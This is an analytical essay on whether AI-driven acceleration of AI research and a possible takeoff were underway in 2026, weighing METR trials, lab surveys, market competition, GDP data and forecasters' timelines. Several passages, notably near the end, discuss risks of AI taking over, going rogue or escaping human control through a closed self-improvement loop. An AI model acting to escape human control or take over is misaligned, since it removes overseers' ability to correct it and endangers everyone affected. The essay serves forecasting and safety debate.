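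Outsiders can check a little of this. Epoch AI studied the public code repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For each accepted change, three AI models estimated how long one experienced engineer would have needed to reproduce it without AI. On a small but growing share of working days, a single contributor produced work that would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours. Anyone can repeat the analysis, but the estimates again come from AI models, and Codex is a product rather than a research project.

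### Code, leadership and progress

Code volume, the share of work that AI leads and the speed of research can each change without the others. Research can speed up much less than code volume grows. Kwa, for example, converts the eightfold rise in code into an uplift of about 2.5. The gap is wider still in the OpenAI figures that Naam cites, where token use grew far faster than the number of experiments.

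The share of work that Claude leads is harder to interpret, because it can rise in two different ways. Suppose a laboratory has 100 hours of necessary work a week. If Claude takes over 26 of those hours and finishes them almost instantly, people have only 74 hours left to do, so the laboratory finishes its necessary work about 1.35 times as fast. If people instead keep doing all 100 hours and Claude adds 35 hours' worth of side projects, Claude still leads 26% of the total, but the necessary work goes no faster.

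AI probably does both work that people would have done anyway and work that they would not have done. In a 2025 survey, Anthropic's staff said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise, according to *Anthropic Study* (2025), a news summary. This included documentation and exploratory work that had once seemed too expensive. An Anthropic engineer later oversaw Claude as it made more than 800 fixes that cut a class of errors a thousandfold, and guessed that a person would have needed four years to do the same. No one would have assigned a person to that job for four years, so the fixes did not save four years of research.

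Even in the favourable case, where Claude takes over necessary work, a factor of 1.35 is well short of the doubling that METR found. If AI caused most of that doubling, it must have done so largely by speeding up work that people still lead. This fits METR's conclusion, as Globaia summarises it, that the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping researchers and that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers do describe "signs of life".

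*Measuring AI R&D Automation* argues that no single measure perfectly tracks either the extent of automation or its effects. It recommends tracking several together, including how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes on capital instead of labour.

### METR's developer trials

Measuring how much faster AI makes people requires comparing the same kind of work with and without it. METR did this in a randomised trial between February and June 2025. It paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they already knew. The developers listed the 246 tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. This prevented them from saving AI for the easy tasks, so a difference in average time would reflect the effect of AI and some chance.

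They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR has since reported a different result from a second trial, which it began in August 2025 with 57 developers, more than 800 tasks and newer tools. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) gives these estimates:

| Developers | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
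|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR did not say that this proved an 18% productivity boost, as Bowley (2026) points out in *METR’s developer productivity research*, though some people online took it that way. Both intervals in the second trial include zero. METR also considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

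Holding back tasks can greatly distort the trial's result. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer has one task like that and ten two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5%. All eleven take 40 hours without AI and 21 with it, a saving of nearly half. If the developer leaves out the long task, the trial records a saving of 5%.

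METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates for this reason, although developers may also overrate AI on the tasks they hold back. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving. Their predictions were therefore somewhat informative, but the gain was modest even where they expected a large one. The largest gains may have been on tasks they never submitted.

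The change from a slowdown to a probable speed-up has at least two causes, and the trials can't show how much each contributed. AI tools improved, and many developers moved from asking for suggestions to handing whole tasks to agents. But the second trial also had mostly different developers, working on a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The ten who returned had chosen to do so. METR bases its conclusion that AI was speeding developers up by early 2026 partly on interviews. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the acceleration from recent models material and the trial method unreliable. People now often run several agents at once and do something else while they wait, which makes the time spent on a task hard to define.

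The trials also covered only open-source developers. Staff at AI companies may gain more from AI because they have stronger models, more computing power and tools built around their own work. The trials measured only programming, and research involves a lot of other work.

### What staff believe

Self-reported gains are much larger than anything the trials measured, and they have grown quickly. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Respondents put their productivity gain at 50%, up from 20% a year earlier, and most said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people in its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. By the autumn the informal figure for internal models was about twelve times.

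The March question covered only projects that people would have worked on anyway, so it excluded the side projects that inflate other measures. Anthropic still expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers overestimate their gains. METR's developers thought AI had cut their time to 80% of normal when it had raised it to 119%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the March poll's figure of four by 1.5 gives a rough corrected figure of about 2.7, close to what Kwa got from code output. People may not make the same error with better tools, though. Months of daily use may have made them better judges, or worse ones, since people who never work without AI have nothing to compare it with.

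Even an accurate figure for one person's output would not show how fast the whole laboratory works. In August, five months after the poll, Anthropic said in its risk report that research was significantly faster than it would be without AI, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's assessment, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz.

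### Research from start to finish

For the loop to run without people, AI must be able to answer research questions. In April 2026 Anthropic published its first demonstration of Claude doing this on an open-ended project. The problem, from AI safety, was whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one well enough to bring out what the stronger one can do. Progress is easy to score because the floor is the weak supervisor's own performance and the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers.

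Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings with one another. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment.

This is a better result than most sceptics would have predicted a year earlier, but the agents had perhaps ten times as many working hours as the two researchers, and their result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The problem also had an unusually clear score, and AI can be extremely good at problems like that. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview reached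 about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs would speed up far less.

Mythos Preview's 64% success rate against researchers overstates how well Claude judges what to try next. The rate covers only 129 moments, which Anthropic picked because the researcher then went off course. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If both rates held in general, researchers would have to choose badly in more than two-thirds of their decisions for the model to be the better guide overall.

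### The weaker readings of "underway"

The first reading, that AI contributes to AI research, is true beyond reasonable doubt, and AI has gone from suggesting lines of code to running whole experiments. The company figures add very little to the index and the time horizons as evidence on the second reading, that progress is faster than before. They measure activity, which has risen so much faster than any measure of progress that it is a poor guide to progress.

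They help most with the third reading, that AI causes the speed-up. It would be strange if agents that design experiments, find faults in training runs and write nearly all the code had no effect on how fast a laboratory works. The lower estimates also roughly agree. Kwa's calculation and the corrected staff poll both give an uplift of between two and three in the first half of 2026, though both depend on generous assumptions. Nobody has tested this with a randomised trial inside a laboratory, and such a trial is becoming harder to run. METR has suggested shorter and better-paid trials, or assigning each person to work entirely with AI or entirely without it, but an AI company would still have to ask some of its researchers to give up the tools for weeks while it competes with other companies.

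## The argument that competition and the economy show no takeoff

People who can't see inside the companies can still watch the market for AI and the wider economy. David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI, argued from the market in a post on X in August 2025, the week OpenAI released GPT-5. The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the post in *David Sacks is correct*, on the blog Marginal Revolution. Its argument runs as follows:

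1. In a rapid takeoff, the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave the others behind and quickly become a superintelligence.
2. Instead, the leading models have similar scores, companies keep overtaking one another, and models are specialising in different things.
3. So no rapid takeoff is happening, and the "Doomer narratives" that predicted one were wrong.

Sacks thought companies overtaking one another "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off". He saw strong progress but attributed it to great engineering. He counted five American companies at the frontier and welcomed the competition because it kept any one company or government from controlling AI. He also acknowledged that "this could change".

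Cowen was pleased with GPT-5 but thought it was evidence against the more extreme scenarios, both utopian and destructive. He found the replies to Sacks rather unconvincing. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* mainly concluded that the fear of one dominant model now looked far-fetched, although Google had once been a newcomer and taken over a search market that seemed settled. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, objected mostly to Sacks's confidence about jobs, citing a survey in which layoffs had jumped 140% in July. Neither article questioned the first premise, which the rest of the argument depends on.

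### How far ahead a leader would be

Suppose two companies follow the same path, one three months behind the other. The table shows how much more efficient the leader's software would be at different speeds of progress.

| Pace of software progress | Leader's advantage from a three-month lead |
|---|---|
| One doubling a year | 1.2 times |
| Twice as fast | 1.4 times |
| Ten times as fast | 5.7 times |
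| Ten times as fast at first, then accelerating (λ = 1.2, β = 1) | 7 times after three months, 26 times after six, over 400 times after eight |

Sacks's premise fits the last row well, because in a strong runaway a small lead becomes enormous within months, even if the rival never slows down. But it fits the second row poorly, because a three-month lead is hard to notice at about twice the old pace, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic. Rivals can also shorten the lag by hiring the leader's staff or copying its methods. A leader that keeps its best model private might be much further ahead than public rankings show.

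Companies can keep overtaking one another however fast AI improves. If two companies alternate releases, each releasing a model every four months, and the frontier rises by 10 index points a year, each new model beats the rival's latest by 1.7 points. If the frontier rises by 20 points a year, the margin is 3.3 points, but the lead still switches every two months. The overtaking stops only when one company gets more than two months ahead of the other.

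Specialisation is the weakest of the three signs, because AI research is a speciality. A model that was outstanding at training other models would be enough to start recursive self-improvement, even if it were mediocre at law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that includes recursive self-improvement as one of eleven fields, alongside chip design and finance. The paper ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but calls it bad at software engineering. If that is right, the best general model may not be the best at speeding up AI research.

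### The order of the models in late 2026

The race is now at least as close as when Sacks described it. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, combines nine benchmarks into an index. On October 27, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Three weeks later, four newer models had passed it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first, and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra second, five points above GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Neon then came third with 61 points, one more than Google's previous model, Gemini 4 Carbon (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

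Google's recovery is the best recent evidence for Sacks's view. The company had gone seven months without releasing a model above its smaller Flash class. Then, at the end of September, Gemini 4 Argon scored 23 points more than Google's last model above Flash and matched GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). A company that far behind should not be able to catch up with a rival in the late stages of a takeoff, so probably no rival was in a takeoff, at least with the models it had released.

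Frequent releases do not necessarily mean rapid progress. Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, but it improved on Carbon by only one point, and its main advantage was that it cost about 17% less per task.

How close the models look also depends on the tests. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) brought forward some changes to its index because the frontier was moving quickly, and dropped a science test on which the best models had no room left to improve. Such tests make models look alike even when they differ. At the end of September, Argon and GPT-6 Astra were tied at 53 on the index. On its next major version, which relies more on private tests, Astra scored 57 and Argon 50.

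The same revision widened the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from 3 points to 12. The open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, and its weights had not yet been released. Its score was 79% of Opus 5.5's, close to the 80% to 90% of frontier capability that Sacks expected from open models, but index points have no natural zero, so the percentage means little. A gap in points is also a poor measure of how far behind a model is in time. A model that is always six months behind trails by 5 points if the frontier rises by 10 points a year, and by 10 if it rises by 20. The lag in months would be more useful for judging takeoff, because it would show whether open developers were falling behind or the frontier was moving faster.

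Competition has stayed close throughout Anthropic's speed-up, so unless METR's estimate is badly wrong, a close race doesn't rule out a speed-up in AI progress.

A limited advantage from being first does not remove the danger that people associate with a takeoff. Sweet (2026) reports in *Who'll win AI race?* that the economist Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, expects being first to matter only in some areas but considers AI going rogue a risk that all countries share.

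### A test taken too early

In August 2025, the feedback loop of AI automating AI research had barely begun. Most of the Anthropic staff surveyed that month could fully hand over only a small part of their work to AI, and six months later Claude still led almost none of the company's research. So even if automated research does produce a runaway leader, we would not expect one to have appeared by August 2025.

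Sacks's observations support the claim that no rapid takeoff was underway in August 2025, but hardly anyone had said one was. They give much less support to his claim that the predictions were wrong, because *AI 2027*, the best-known takeoff scenario of that year, placed the explosion two years in the future.

His evidence does count against Yudkowsky's older idea that a few changes to a mind's design could produce a sudden jump in capability. If such a change were available and hard to copy, one company might have pulled away even without automated research. Instead, several companies have kept reaching similar levels within months of each other.

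GPT-5 also drew new readers to the sceptical work of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, who did not welcome all the attention. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they asked how reliable people's evidence could have been if one product update changed their view of where AI was heading.

### AI as normal technology

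Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject fast takeoff scenarios in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Their own case does not depend on who leads the race. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They offer this view as a description of AI today, a prediction, and advice on how to treat it. They also consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent.

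They separate progress in AI into stages that move at different speeds. Invention is developing new methods, such as large language models. Innovation is turning those methods into products. Adoption is deciding to use a product, and diffusion is the slower process of a whole industry changing around it. In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, creating the next language model is invention, using it in a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to rely on the tool is diffusion.

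The use of AI can lag far behind its capability. Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users could already select stronger reasoning models, but fewer than 1% of free users and fewer than 7% of paying users used one on any given day, according to figures from Altman that Narayanan cites in an interview with O'Reilly.

This is a good argument against expecting sudden change in the economy, but a hard takeoff is a claim about capability. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, lists three beliefs that often go together: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon after. Slow diffusion is evidence against the third belief but hardly affects the first two. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly distinguishes faster improvement in models from effects on society, and suggests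 that better models will probably remove fewer of the barriers to those effects than people assume.

Narayanan also argues that the outside world limits how fast AI capability can develop, a view he and Cotra discuss in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* A self-driving car or an agent that books travel has to fail in real conditions before its developers can fix the failures. Collecting that experience takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects. The argument is convincing for such products, but AI research depends much less on outside tests.

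Narayanan's position on self-improvement has become more qualified. In the O'Reilly interview, he did not expect it to be an exception to the usual patterns of slow change. In a July 2026 keynote, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he called the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, and gave recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. He still thought no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

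In September, Narayanan explained why he expects the human bottleneck to remain. People can hand AI any work they understand well enough to specify as a task. They are left with the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to write down. He therefore predicts that automating every task in most office jobs would cause no sudden break. He also thinks the bottleneck helps people keep control of AI and that a fully closed loop of self-improvement could take that control away, so he considers such a loop a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses.

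### From written code to used software

Programming is the best place to test these ideas because it has adopted AI faster than almost any other work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who had started using AI tools with similarly active developers in the same week one year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the later year might have been using AI privately.

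Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, changed their output as follows:

| Stage of production | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits therefore rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next. In the formula for partly automated research given earlier, that elasticity would limit output to about 2.5 times its old level if AI did half the tasks, and to about 22 times if it did nine-tenths. These limits are illustrative, because the formula describes a simpler process than theirs.

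Each doubling in lines of code came with about a tenth of a doubling in releases, almost the same ratio as between tokens and experiments in Naam's figures for OpenAI. The match may be a coincidence, but both cases fit a process in which AI greatly increases output in the early stages while people limit how much gets through the later ones.

Users have gained even less. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps have been released since the middle of 2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of the four. A growing share of new apps fail to find even a modest audience. Either the extra apps are poor, or people need more time to discover them.

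The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use, which is the kind most relevant to an AI laboratory. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) partly fills this gap with data from 718 firms. Coding agents raised productivity at these firms too, but the gains again did not fully carry through to output. The main obstacle was code review. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent more of the code back for changes.

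These studies are strong evidence against treating code volume as a measure of progress, but weaker evidence about a feedback loop at an AI company. A count of releases misses improvements within each release, and a laboratory can use its training code without attracting new customers. The bottleneck may also move. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the researchers expect better AI to handle some of the later stages too.

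### The AI boom in the GDP figures

Furman has produced both the largest and one of the smallest well-known figures for AI's effect on the American economy. Fortune (2025) reported his calculation that investment in information-processing equipment and software, which was only 4% of GDP, accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% counting the stock market boom that came with it.

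The two figures measure different things. The first adds up spending by category, including spending on imported chips. For the second, Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate how large GDP would have been without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. Imported equipment made up about 1 percentage point of that, and imports do not add to GDP. Higher interest rates also held back other investment, such as housing. Furman had already warned in 2025 that growth would not have been close to zero without the boom.

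Furman's 0.3% estimate covers only the spending on building AI, though it is often taken as a judgment on AI as a whole. He left out any productivity gains from using the data centres, so the estimate would be the same if they stood idle. He believes such gains are beginning, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026) also judge AI's effect on national productivity to be small so far. They attribute the recent pickup in productivity mostly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI, and they found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* goes further, arguing that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjusting for hours worked or for how intensively firms use their workers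 and equipment.

Furman expects growth in output per hour to rise from about 1.5% a year to 2.5%, not to the 10% that some in Silicon Valley hope for, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet Yicai. The extra percentage point would be a great success by historical standards, but 2.5% is far below the 19% annual growth that even a slow takeoff implies under Christiano's definition.

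Yet in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), Furman argues that about ten people with AI could now do most of what his staff of about 35 did at the Council of Economic Advisers. He distinguishes this work from deciding what such a council should do next. If he is even roughly right, AI's abilities are well ahead of its effect on output, and small productivity gains are a poor guide to them.

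### A takeoff the statistics would miss

A takeoff inside a few laboratories could leave output figures unchanged at first, partly because of how statisticians measure research. They generally value the research a company does for itself at what it costs, since it has no market price. If a laboratory with the same payroll and chips began making discoveries ten times as fast, its measured research output would hardly change. The difference would appear in GDP only after the company sold better products or other firms used them to produce more. If the takeoff lasted six months, most of those sales and productivity gains would come after it ended.

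In November, a reader put a version of the output argument to Patel from everyday experience. The reader used AI every day at work, saw nothing like the progress Patel described, and asked whether Patel had a real job that involved using it daily. Patel replied that he had long argued that today's models are less productive because they lack basic abilities to learn, and that it was naive to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all office work. His reply is consistent with his forecast, which depends on AI research rather than office work. But it is hard to say what evidence could count against a takeoff if ordinary work and GDP cannot, and the most informative laboratory data are secret.

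Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. People who expect a takeoff can use slow adoption to explain every flat productivity figure, and people who think AI is a normal technology can use it to explain every leap in capability. The normal-technology view is also meant to hold "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, which is a generous exception.

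The takeoff thesis becomes testable again if its supporters commit to a date. A hard takeoff takes at most about a year, so anyone who says that one began in the autumn of 2026 should expect AI far beyond human ability by late 2027. Unless companies keep that AI to themselves, its effects should appear in software before they appear in GDP, because it could write programs, review code, and choose which products to build. The large gap that Demirer and colleagues found between the increase in code written and the increase in software released should then shrink. If developers in 2028 are still writing many times more code but releasing only 30% more software, people will still be the bottleneck, and slow diffusion will be a weak explanation for the missing effects.

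Narayanan has made a prediction that could fail sooner. Anthropic has charted its own research by level of automation. He expects no sudden change as the share of work at the second-highest level approaches 100%. If the pace of progress keeps rising with that share, he is wrong about the bottleneck. If the share nears 100% and the pace stays at about twice its old level, people who expect an explosion will need a better explanation for its absence than customers being slow to adopt AI.

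## What forecasters conclude from the evidence

Some forecasters have already committed to dates. In November 2026, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, several of them moved their dates much earlier, while others saw the same evidence and hardly changed theirs.

### From behind schedule to ahead of it

In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the scenario's predictions for its first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, but measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and staff to slow, which would make it later. By July, new data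 had raised the 65% figure to about 75%.

For its own forecasts, the group used a milestone it calls the automated coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Part of the change came from METR's revised tasks and from newer models, which led the group to assume that time horizons double every four months or so instead of every five and a half. Another part came from Kokotajlo's own judgement. He had thought an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he lowered the requirement to one year. With a doubling every four months, that change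 alone brings his date forward by about six months, roughly a third of his total shift.

Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any horizon would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore adds a method based on coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so the forecasters estimated how quickly the excess over 1 doubles and extended that trend. Their dates moved only slightly earlier, and they felt somewhat more confident in them.

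That was in mid-August. By November 10, Lifland and colleagues had concluded from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is METR's pace of 2 divided by the 1.2 that its guess implies without AI. In August, even under Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of one before 2029, so his median moved at least a year earlier. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

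By their reckoning, the speed-up from AI is now five months ahead of *AI 2027*. This doesn't contradict the 75% from July, which averages many measurable quantities, whereas the November comparison covers only how much AI accelerates progress. They tried several methods of turning the new evidence into a date:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of their model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
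| Extend the recent improvement in AI's choice of experiments in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend self-reported uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming that software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |

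The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods start from figures about one company. If METR's factor of 1.4 for all developers is a better guide than its factor of 2 for Anthropic, the same arithmetic gives a speed-up from AI of only 1.3. The February date is also fragile, since the forecast moved later when Lifland and colleagues required the model to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May as well. A model that gave the result less than a 4% chance may well be wrong, as they believe, but METR's estimate is rough, and error in it could explain some of the surprise.

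### Others who moved

Paul Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow, in a podcast interview from November 16 (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). In 2018 he gave similar odds to a fast takeoff, a much less specific outcome. He also said in the interview that the risk of AI taking over within the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if companies pressed ahead at full speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises his view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can, a figure that is not limited to one year.

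If superintelligence arrived by late 2027 and world output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition. He now wants companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, if a company stopped for safety reasons, someone else might run a stolen copy of its model.

He was alarmed before METR's report came out, although Mowshowitz lists his forecast among the reactions to it. On September 10, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He gave the interview as a private citizen, though he was then joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team and has since joined its board.

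Forecasters also influence one another. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) was already shortening timelines from years towards months when the interview came out, and treats the interview as a further reason to shorten them. That is sensible if Christiano knows things that Häggström does not, but when forecasters respond to each other's views, the number who changed their minds overstates the amount of new evidence.

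Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, even though he has spent a year and a half stressing how poorly today's models learn.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks many people should have revised their views months earlier, and asks whether they really needed three people from METR before they would believe what Anthropic and OpenAI said about their own pace. This criticism is only partly fair, because Anthropic said in August that its research was not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, and overall progress speeds up less than research does. Anyone who believed Anthropic would have expected a smaller acceleration than METR found.

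In May, before all this, Jack Clark argued in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that there was at least a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. He did not expect this in 2026, but thought a weaker model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two. Clark co-founded Anthropic, but he drew mainly on public results. On a test of reproducing published research from its code, the best score rose from about 21% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On a harder test, in which AI trains small models to do better on benchmarks, the best systems scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions that human researchers had trained.

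The argument depends on what kind of work AI research is. Clark thinks most of it consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so AI could advance itself without radical ideas, though more slowly. In a later newsletter, *Self-sustaining AI viruses; pacing AI progress; confusion about AI and creativity*, he called one result "somewhat bearish" for short timelines. In the summer study mentioned earlier, agents worked on questions from unpublished papers, and the human authors scored the two resulting papers as a reject and a strong reject. Clark concluded that the singularity could be delayed but did not give a new probability. Two papers by one model are thin evidence, and the same newsletter covers OpenAI's use of AI to solve ten open problems in mathematics and computer science.

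### Misses in both directions

Ryan Greenblatt, like the AI Futures Project's model, forecast a smaller speed-up than Lifland and colleagues infer. His range for the year was 1.15 to 1.3 times, well below their 1.7, but it may have been right. METR would not be surprised if the whole acceleration at Anthropic were only 1.3 times, and if AI caused 80% of that, its contribution would fall within Greenblatt's range.

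Other forecasts were too high. *AI 2027* overestimated progress on measurable quantities in 2025. According to Clark's May essay, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it not unreasonable to expect AI to handle tasks of about 100 hours by the end of 2026. In November, METR's best figure for public models was 27 hours. METR had switched to harder tasks by then, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but these cases suggest that forecasters have not consistently been too cautious.

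### Why one panel says 2050

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives much later dates. In April and May, the institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

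Ege Erdil's forecast falls between the panel's and the AI Futures Project's. Erdil, who co-wrote the survey of idea-production estimates discussed earlier, debated Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), three weeks after METR's report. The table compares these forecasts.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
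| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Clark | AI that could build its successor without people | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
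| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Expert panel | AI better than strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 |

The forecasts differ partly because they concern different milestones. AI could take over AI research years before it outperformed good lawyers, managers and therapists, and the panel's milestone is met only when AI outperforms good workers in every such occupation. The panel's forecast of 2050 could therefore be compatible with Clark's or Mowshowitz's if a long delay separates the two milestones.

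But the AI Futures Project also forecasts AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, which is about as demanding as the panel's milestone. Its members give this up to a 65% chance before 2028, so the difference in questions explains very little of the gap of more than twenty years between the two groups' forecasts. Timing also explains little of it. The panel answered before METR's report, but in April, also before the report, Kokotajlo already expected an automated coder by mid-2028 and Lifland by mid-2030. The panel's dates also assume that the milestone arrives this century. Including the possibility that it never arrives would push the medians later.

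Medians also make the two camps look further apart than they are about the next few years. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, yet he gives about a one in five chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. Someone whose median is 2050 could also see a real chance of one by 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%, but he and Erdil agreed that their difference was not huge and that society needs a plan either way. They differ more clearly about 2027, when Kokotajlo expects superintelligence and Erdil expects AI that can beat any game sold on Steam and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

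### Sceptics who stayed put

Several sceptics considered the autumn's evidence and kept their conclusions. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argue that each gain takes more research than the last, and Ramez Naam points to how often AI still needs help inside the laboratories. METR's latest tests did not surprise Sayash Kapoor.

None of this conflicts with METR's main finding, because these sceptics mostly doubt that the loop can sustain itself. They should still become slightly less doubtful, since a loop about to sustain itself would probably produce an acceleration like this one first. How much less doubtful depends on how often an acceleration of this size would level off, and there are no past cases from which to estimate that.

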